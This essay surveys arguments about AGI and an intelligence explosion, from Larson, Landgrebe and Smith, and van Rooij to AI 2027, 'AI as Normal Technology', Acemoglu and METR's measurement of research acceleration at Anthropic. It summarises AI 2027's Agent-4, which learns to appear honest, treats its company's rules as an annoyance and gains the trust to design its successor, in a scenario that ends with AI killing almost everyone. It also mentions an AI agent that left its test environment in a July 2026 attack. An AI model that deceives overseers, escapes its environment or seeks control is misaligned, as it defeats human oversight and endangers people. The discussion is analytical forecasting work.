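In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson based his case on three kinds of inference. *Deduction* works out what must be true if the premises are. *Induction* generalises from examples. *Abduction*, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, is guessing an explanation for something. A person who comes home to a wet lawn may guess that it has rained, but will probably blame a sprinkler if the street is dry. Larson's argument is roughly this:

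1. General intelligence depends on abduction, in everyday conversation as much as in science.
2. Deduction and induction do not add up to abduction.
3. Older AI programs used deduction, and machine learning uses induction.
4. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
5. Therefore AGI needs a discovery that nobody has made, and more data will not replace it.

The "myth" of Larson's title is that AGI is inevitable and that researchers are already well on the way to it. He did not say that AGI was impossible.

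The third premise conflates how a system learns with what it can do afterwards. Training a language model is a kind of induction, but that does not settle whether the trained model can guess explanations. Natural selection does not guess explanations, yet it produced brains that do. Language models now find faults in software, which involves guessing a cause from the symptoms, then checking the guess. Larson's fourth premise may still be true in that nobody can write down the rules for doing this well, but training has made such rules unnecessary, as it did for Dreyfus's problem of picking out what is relevant.

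### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a stronger claim than Larson. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer critics:

1. A computer can reproduce the behaviour of a system only if somebody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of it, by hand or by training.
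2. Human intelligence is the product of a *complex system*, a person in natural and social surroundings, which keeps changing and has no fixed range of possible states.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

The mathematical part concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, in which a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. The average over all gamblers grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds a stake of £100 has become about £13,000 on average, because of a few enormous winners. But a typical gambler wins half the rounds and loses half, which multiplies the money by 0.9 every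 two rounds and leaves about 52 pence.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic, because people keep producing situations unlike any before. Guarantees about a learning algorithm's performance hold only if new data follow the same distribution as the training data, so good results in training do not guarantee good results later.

The machine may still succeed without a guarantee. People also learn from a limited past, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond well to situations it has not prepared for. They are materialists, so they accept that a physical system can do this. The gamble is not ergodic, yet a few lines of code can simulate it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, so their case must depend on the claim that nobody can obtain good enough models of those systems.

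How closely a machine must model the brain depends on the machine's purpose. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and nobody will measure that. But a machine can beat a chess champion without modelling the champion's brain, and a machine that designed better AI would not have to reproduce the rest of human life either.

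Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the test scores that companies publish, with some reason. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorisation inflated the models' scores, while some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test cannot show that an ability is missing.

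### Van Rooij's proof

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most precise of these arguments. It claims to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is *intractable*, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that only small cases are solvable. For example, if the work doubled with every added detail, 100 details would take about 10³⁰ steps, or 40,000 years for a computer doing a billion billion steps a second.

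They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. Each example in the data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. To succeed, Ingenia needs only a modest probability of finding a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If a situation takes *n* binary digits to describe, an advantage over chance of 1/*n*², or 1/*n* to any other fixed power, is enough.

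The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of 0s and 1s, each with an answer that is also 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to find out which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.
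3. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
4. Give this method examples from the source, treating each string as a "situation" and each answer as a "behaviour".
5. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
6. If the best program beats a coin toss, some program can predict the answers. If it doesn't, almost certainly none can.
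7. Ingenia's method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts step 2, so no such method exists.

The result in step 2 depends on an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody had proved by early December 2026.

The more serious problem, which Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that the examples in step 4 may have nothing to do with people, although Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour. A method could be excellent at learning what people do even if it were useless at learning the output of a cipher. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate, which computer scientists already knew.

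Guerzhoy supports this by applying the same proof to other tasks. The proof uses no facts about human beings, so it would equally "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell light images from dark ones.

To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that behaviour fitting that description is hard to learn. They would also have to allow for *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first mastered ImageNet had a structure well suited to pictures, and some other structure might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour.

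Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems fail even Ingenia's low standard. This is hard to believe, because chatbots give sensible answers to questions most of the time, and a random string of letters almost never would.

*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the intractability claim and adds that the sun will die out before anybody creates AGI through machine learning. Even a sound version of the proof could not support that timescale, because it would show how fast the required computation grows but not how much computation human-level situations require.

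### "The AI Con"

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that companies are overselling nearly everything they call AI. They consider "AI" a marketing term for technologies with little in common, such as programs that recommend videos, transcribe speech, decide who gets welfare benefits or generate text. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and think readers supply all the meaning in the output. They also think warnings of catastrophe help sell the product, because a machine that might end the world sounds impressive. Like the critics who coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and related movements, they regard hopes and fears about superintelligence as one ideology.

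Bender and Hanna argue that the hype hides several harms. Poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, label the data and filter out disturbing material. Companies take the work of writers and artists without asking or paying. Employers use the promise of automation to make jobs worse, and governments may offer poor people a chatbot while richer people keep their doctors, teachers and lawyers. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water.

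A 2023 case fits this account well. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States decided to close its telephone helpline soon after the staff voted to unionize, and planned to rely on a chatbot called Tessa instead. It took Tessa offline within days of reports that the chatbot was giving users weight-loss advice.

The argument about marketing is less convincing. A company can profit from a true claim, and Turing and Good worried about losing control of machines long before companies sold chatbots.

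### Unsolved problems and freelance jobs

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely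 new construction. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed.

These results avoid the problem of leaked test answers, because nobody had the answers beforehand. They refute Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will be unable to handle sequences of words or symbols that are not in their training data, since a new proof is such a sequence. Landgrebe and Smith's article is dated three days after the release of the Unique Games proof and does not discuss AI's results in mathematics. They could answer that mathematics has explicit rules and is not a complex system. That would protect their claim about social life, but much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results.

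The same evidence counts against Larson's forecast, because finding a new construction involves guessing what might work. It also refutes the comparison with n-gram models. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and catapults, so the octopus test has failed as a prediction about the systems people use. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that these systems learned from more than text.

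The proofs do not affect van Rooij and colleagues' main conclusion, because a machine can prove theorems without behaving like a person. Their article is mainly a warning to cognitive scientists not to mistake AI systems for models of the human mind. That is still good advice, but it has little bearing on an intelligence explosion.

Even the best AI agents still fail on more than half of the freelance projects they are tested on. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

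AI failures on the index are the best current evidence for the deflationary side. A freelancer often has to work out what a client wants from an incomplete description, and no program like Lean can check whether the result is right. Landgrebe and Smith would expect machines to struggle with such work. They also blame unreviewed AI code for outages at companies such as Amazon, though they call language models very effective in software engineering when people check the output carefully. But the best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, so the remaining failures are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

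None of these results settles whether a language model means anything by what it writes. Guerzhoy finds two arguments in Bender and Koller's paper. The first is that a model cannot learn how the world works from text, a claim that evidence can count against. The second is that predicting text is the wrong kind of activity to produce meaning, and Guerzhoy thinks arguments of this type resist precise formulation in terms of computation. The second argument could still be right, but like Searle's, it gives no reason to expect that machines will stop improving.

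Most of the harms that Bender and Hanna describe do not depend on whether AI works well. Taking an artist's work without permission is no fairer if the resulting pictures are good, and a competent helpline chatbot would give employers more reason to lay off staff. Their complaint that poor people will get worse care from machines does depend on quality, so it could weaken as the machines improve.

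## Superintelligence forecasts against AI as normal technology, 2025 and 2026

People can hold a deflationary view of AI without claiming that some tasks will always be beyond machines. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable than it is today, but to change society over decades, as electricity did. They published this view in April 2025, twelve days after a group of forecasters described AI taking over its own development during 2027.

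### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of an invented American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it livelier. The main steps are:

1. In 2025 AI agents run errands and write code unreliably. OpenBrain trains a model, Agent-1, that is especially good at helping with AI research.
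2. During 2026 Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's work, and AI begins to take some jobs elsewhere.
3. In March 2027 Agent-3 writes code better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed.
4. People still decide what to study and which experiments to run, a skill the forecasters call "research taste". OpenBrain trains its AI to do this too, and by September 2027 Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.
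5. Agent-4 starts designing its own successor, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

The forecasters measure the acceleration by comparing OpenBrain's algorithmic progress with what its staff would achieve without AI. Algorithmic progress is progress from better methods, excluding the effect of more chips.

| Date in the story | System | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
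| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

Agent-3's enormous workforce makes methods improve only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns from extra coding. Better methods account for only about half of AI progress, so the overall pace roughly doubles. The forecast therefore already allows for bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described. It depends much more on the next six months, when the speed-up in methods grows from fourfold to fiftyfold. In that time OpenBrain's AI has to acquire research taste, which is hard to train because data are scarce and it takes a long time to find out whether an experiment was a good choice.

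OpenBrain also cannot tell honest answers from answers that only look honest, so its training rewards both. Agent-4 ends up caring about succeeding at tasks and treats the company's rules as an annoyance. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing China, and superintelligent AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time and people keep control.

### How the forecast has held up

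Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted models that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports, as Kokotajlo and colleagues recount on the *AI 2027* website. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. One scenario is a small sample, but the result fits their view that a technology's abilities are easier to predict than its consequences.

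In a note added in November 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI, but that each of them had thought it somewhat more likely than not to come later. Their dates changed considerably during 2026. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, reached when the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

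| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's middle estimate | Eli Lifland's middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, they had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 to be 85%, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted, though its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction.

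By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had brought their dates forward, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They also made a simple calculation from Kokotajlo's guesses that AI made programmers twice as fast, that an automated coder would make them twenty times as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who Kokotajlo thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A doubling time of eight months would move the date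 to mid-2029.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down, and called for an industry-wide pause. Their main reason is a METR report on Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has sped up overall progress there to 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months ahead of the scenario. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. The evidence comes from one company and they wrote the update in a hurry, so the new date deserves less confidence than its precision suggests. Still, every revision they made in 2026 moved the date earlier, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most other forecasters had also underestimated the pace of progress.

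Events in 2026 also differed from the scenario in ways that a single measure of pace leaves out. Its account of the year includes nothing like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. In the scenario, the leading company wants to go faster and its weaker rivals ask for regulation, but that month the head of Anthropic, one of the leading companies, called for slowing the development of the most advanced models.

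### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They mean the title as a description of AI today, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it. Their central claim is that better AI does not change society until people have turned it into products, adopted those products and reorganised their work around them. Each stage has its own pace and needs its own kind of evidence, as Narayanan showed in slides for a World Bank conference:

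| Stage | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks |
| Applications | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much it helps users |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each person | Economic statistics |

The history of electricity shows why the last stage takes so long. Many American factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Better motors alone would not have brought those gains much sooner.

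Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan thinks AI has largely exhausted what it can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, needed experience on real roads to improve the cars, but could put more cars on the road only after improving them. This argument is weaker for programming and mathematics, where software can check millions of attempts before anyone adopts the system.

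Safety-critical uses spread most slowly, because a mistake can kill somebody and good test results may not carry over to real use. One of the essay's examples is a program that the software company Epic sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes "predicted" sepsis that a doctor had already noticed. Failures like this give hospitals, regulators and insurers good reason to move slowly. More capable AI might avoid such errors, but somebody would still have to verify that it did.

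### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but are far more powerful, because they have better tools, more knowledge and larger institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think an AI's power will depend mainly on the money, machines and authority people let it use. Organisations can limit these with permissions, audits and emergency shut-offs even as the AI becomes more intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

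"AI as Normal Technology" also doubts that intelligence brings unlimited advantages in every field. AI is far better than people at chess, but the paper makes two predictions that are useful because they could prove wrong. It predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits anyone's accuracy.

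*AI 2027* contains a good reply to the argument about power. Agent-4 appears trustworthy, so OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor. It therefore has no need to escape from the company's data centre, and does not try. Limits on AI are effective only if the people in charge want to keep them, and competition gives them a reason to drop them. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could defer to AI on most of their big decisions. People in such a company would still hold the authority but might rarely use it.

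The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the AI agent responsible left its test environment without permission. They could answer that ordinary computer security failed, and that people know how to improve it. That may be right, but AI systems are also getting better at finding security weaknesses.

### What "normal" does not mean

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI's likely effects to those of the industrial revolution, although many readers take "normal" to mean unimportant. He adds, "We're not AI skeptics." The effects of a normal technology can also be hard to predict. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that chatbots' harmful effects on some users' mental health surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They admit that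 "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but thought it would not show what they were arguing against.

The title still draws complaints from both sides. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of granting that AI's effects will be large, then using sound points about benchmarks and slow adoption to make them seem small. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a university series on AI in education, the educational technology critic Audrey Watters (2026) objects to accepting AI as normal at all. The first complaint is partly fair, because readers easily take "slow" to mean "small", and a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would be enormous even if it took fifty years.

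In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined several of the *AI 2027* forecasters in publishing a list of points they agreed on. They accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved how to align AI with human intentions, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagreed greatly about whether strong AGI is near.

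Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improvement has shifted a little. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power are external to the AI. In his July 2026 lecture, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. The newer position is easier to defend, but it makes the framework less useful for judging whether such a discontinuity is coming.

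Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) on the same day as the forecasters' November update. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Their main example is medicine. AI may discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years, so they ask whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe. This is a sensible programme, but it complicates their forecast, because AI would change society sooner than past technologies did if governments adopted their reforms.

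### Acemoglu's small number

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. He meant total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation multiplies three figures:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the work that people do, weighted by pay.
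2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all work.
3. AI would cut labour costs in that work by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving would be about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53%, because some of the remaining tasks would be harder for AI to learn.

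The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs come from studies of early AI. The cost saving is an average from two studies, one of ChatGPT and one of an older customer-service assistant based on GPT-3, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision. Doubling all three inputs would multiply the result by eight, to about 5.3%. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI will speed up science, the effect singularitarians care about most. His estimate is best read as a forecast of what would happen if AI stopped improving in about 2023 and companies gradually adopted it.

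Narayanan's slides cite later surveys in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If people are 25% more productive in those hours, overall output per hour rises by 0.125–0.875%. The top of that range already exceeds Acemoglu's ten-year figure, though the two measures of productivity are not quite the same. The low share of hours also supports Narayanan's point that many people can try a technology long before it changes most of their work.

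The newest evidence in the forecasters' August update is about how much AI speeds up programmers. A METR study published in February 2026 found that AI made them 4–20% faster, which METR thought was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. Programmers adopted AI unusually early, so even the higher figure would not show how much AI speeds up work in other occupations.

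### Late 2026: Clark, Williams and Smith

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and officials in a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok that "the singularity is here" (Clark 2026, reprinted in *Import AI 477*). Clark thinks AI can reverse the long trend of ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, AI has helped to solve famous mathematical problems, and it can design viruses and operate laboratory equipment. He stresses that much of this comes from the same models.

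Clark quotes Vinge's description of the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded", but he asks his audience to accept a milder conclusion, that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years. His examples are good evidence for this, but weaker evidence that each generation of AI will improve the next one faster, because ten times as much code need not mean ten times as much progress. Clark has a financial interest in the subject, and he acknowledges his part in what he describes.

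In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same successes. He accepts that AI systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but thinks this is far from a self-sustaining process. He compares it to origin-of-life research, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another. He also asks what measure of success could have led an optimising machine from Newton's physics to Einstein's.

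The comparison with cells is a useful warning against treating a collection of separate achievements as an explosion. But an intelligence explosion need not be self-sustaining in Klainerman's strict sense, because it could begin while people still supplied electricity, chips and some of the ideas. His question about Einstein can be answered in the same way as Larson's argument about abduction, since natural selection had no measure of success for physics either.

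The philosopher Dan Williams takes a position between Clark's and Klainerman's. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the superintelligence view into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon after. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, and Williams defends a "responsible" scepticism that accepts the direction singularitarians predict but disputes how fast and how far AI will go. Responsible sceptics do not call language models stochastic parrots or assume that the human mind has an ingredient no machine could copy.

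Like Thorstad, Williams argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence. He admits that no sceptical argument he knows, including this one, is decisive, so sceptics have to plan for the possibility that they are wrong. This seems the right conclusion, but agreement about the direction of change leaves open how fast it will come, and a society with forty years to change its schools, courts and labour laws is in a very different position from one with three.

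In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) doubts that people should be arguing about an explosion at all. He notes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow down before it arrives. He summarises the writer Ramez Naam's case against an explosion, which is that AI can automate only short pieces of research and that each advance will need far more computing power and money than the last. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years, because researchers can check the results and let machines practise thousands of times.

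The answer to Smith's question depends on the danger. In *AI 2027*, the danger of biological weapons comes before superintelligence. In July 2027, outside testers retrain a cheap new model on biological weapons data and find that it could guide amateurs, though the public version resists such misuse as long as nobody steals the model. Somebody who worries mainly about weapons or jobs therefore does not need to know whether AI progress will accelerate sharply. The speed of progress matters a great deal for controlling AI, however, because slow progress would give people time to notice and correct a badly trained system before it helped to train the next one.

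### Where the forecasts differ

Much of the evidence cited in this argument fits both views. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will take only some jobs in late 2026 and that government departments will adopt it slowly, so slow adoption so far does not count against it. New benchmark records likewise don't count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect rapid progress on benchmarks. In their guide, they also warn readers not to adopt their view merely because a new model was disappointing.

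The two views do differ about the following:

| Observation | *AI 2027* forecasters | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended AI research | AI surpasses the best people, probably in 2027 | AI lags here long after it masters tasks that software can check |
| Time from such AI to a transformed economy | A few years at most | Decades |
| Forecasting elections and persuading people | AI far surpasses trained people | AI does little better than trained people |
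| Control of advanced AI | People hand over authority to systems they cannot check | Organisations keep effective limits in place |

Evidence will probably come first for the row about research, since the forecasters have committed to a date. The row about the economy is harder to test early, because their scenario includes a way around the slow adoption seen with past technologies. In it, superintelligent AI designs robots and factories after 2027, and governments create special zones where it can build them without the usual delays. A superintelligence could plan the kind of reorganisation that factory owners in 1900 had to work out for themselves when they adopted electric motors, though it would still need permission, materials and time to build.

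The forecasters could therefore be right that AI capability will grow explosively, and Narayanan and Kapoor right that the economy will change more slowly than the scenario predicts. For example, AI companies might no longer need human researchers by the end of 2027, while hospitals and factories in 2030 still work much as they do now.

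## Whether AI is speeding up AI research, 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027 depend heavily on what AI is already doing inside the companies that build it. People who say AI is speeding up AI research may mean any of three things. *Partial automation* means that AI does some of the research work people used to do. A *faster pace* means that models are improving more quickly than before. An *accelerating loop* means that each generation of AI speeds up work on the next by more than the previous generation did, so the pace keeps rising.

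Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some scale of ability. If AI starts writing most of the code but researchers wait as long as ever for experiments to finish, the models may still gain only 10 points. If they start gaining 20 points every year, the pace has doubled once and then stayed the same. If they gain 20, then 40, then 80, because each model is a better researcher than the last, there is a feedback loop. A company could also double its pace for reasons unrelated to AI, such as hiring better people.

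### The claim that self-improvement always stalls

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper dated 30 November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis wrote that nobody had observed what Good described. He claimed that every experiment designed to test self-improvement had shown "modest gains over one or two cycles followed by rapid plateauing and convergence". He added that people, not models, had come up with every major new design since 2023.

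His main example is poor. He points out that OpenAI's reasoning models stop gaining much after a few extra steps of reasoning, but this concerns how long a model thinks about one question. It is little evidence about whether the model could help build a better model.

El Louadi also presents a graph in which AI progress from 2012 to 2025 follows a smooth line with no sign of acceleration. The graph plots expected performance, which he calculated from the growth in computing power used for training with a formula published in 2020, rather than measured performance. The line could therefore bend only if the growth in computing power changed, and it would have looked the same if AI had been inventing better training methods throughout the period.

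His last argument is that if AI were automating its own improvement, each advance should take less effort than the one before. Instead, yearly spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion in five years, while the yearly gain on a well-known multiple-choice test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The best models already scored around 90% on that test, so the gains had to shrink. His point about rising spending is more serious and does not depend on the test.

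### How much of the work AI does

The evidence for partial automation is now strong. In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. They also cite OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Clark of Anthropic, and academics who work for neither company.

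They expect automation to matter so much because AI can be copied. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more.

If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The rise from 1% is remarkable, but companies presumably hand over the easiest work first. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's figures and finds that AI might do nearly all the research by the end of 2027. His projection assumes that the last quarter of the work will be about as easy to hand over as the first.

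Other measures of automation are less precise. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as they once had, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In informal polls that October, its staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In May, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and noted that people answering similar surveys had often misjudged AI's effect.

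### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence of a faster pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, but did not themselves try the unreleased models.

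METR measured progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
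| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence METR saw | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The main figure means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The third row shows how fragile that figure is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

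METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The method may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to tests than other companies' models. Most of the team settled on a pace about twice the earlier one for tasks with clear instructions and results that can be scored.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

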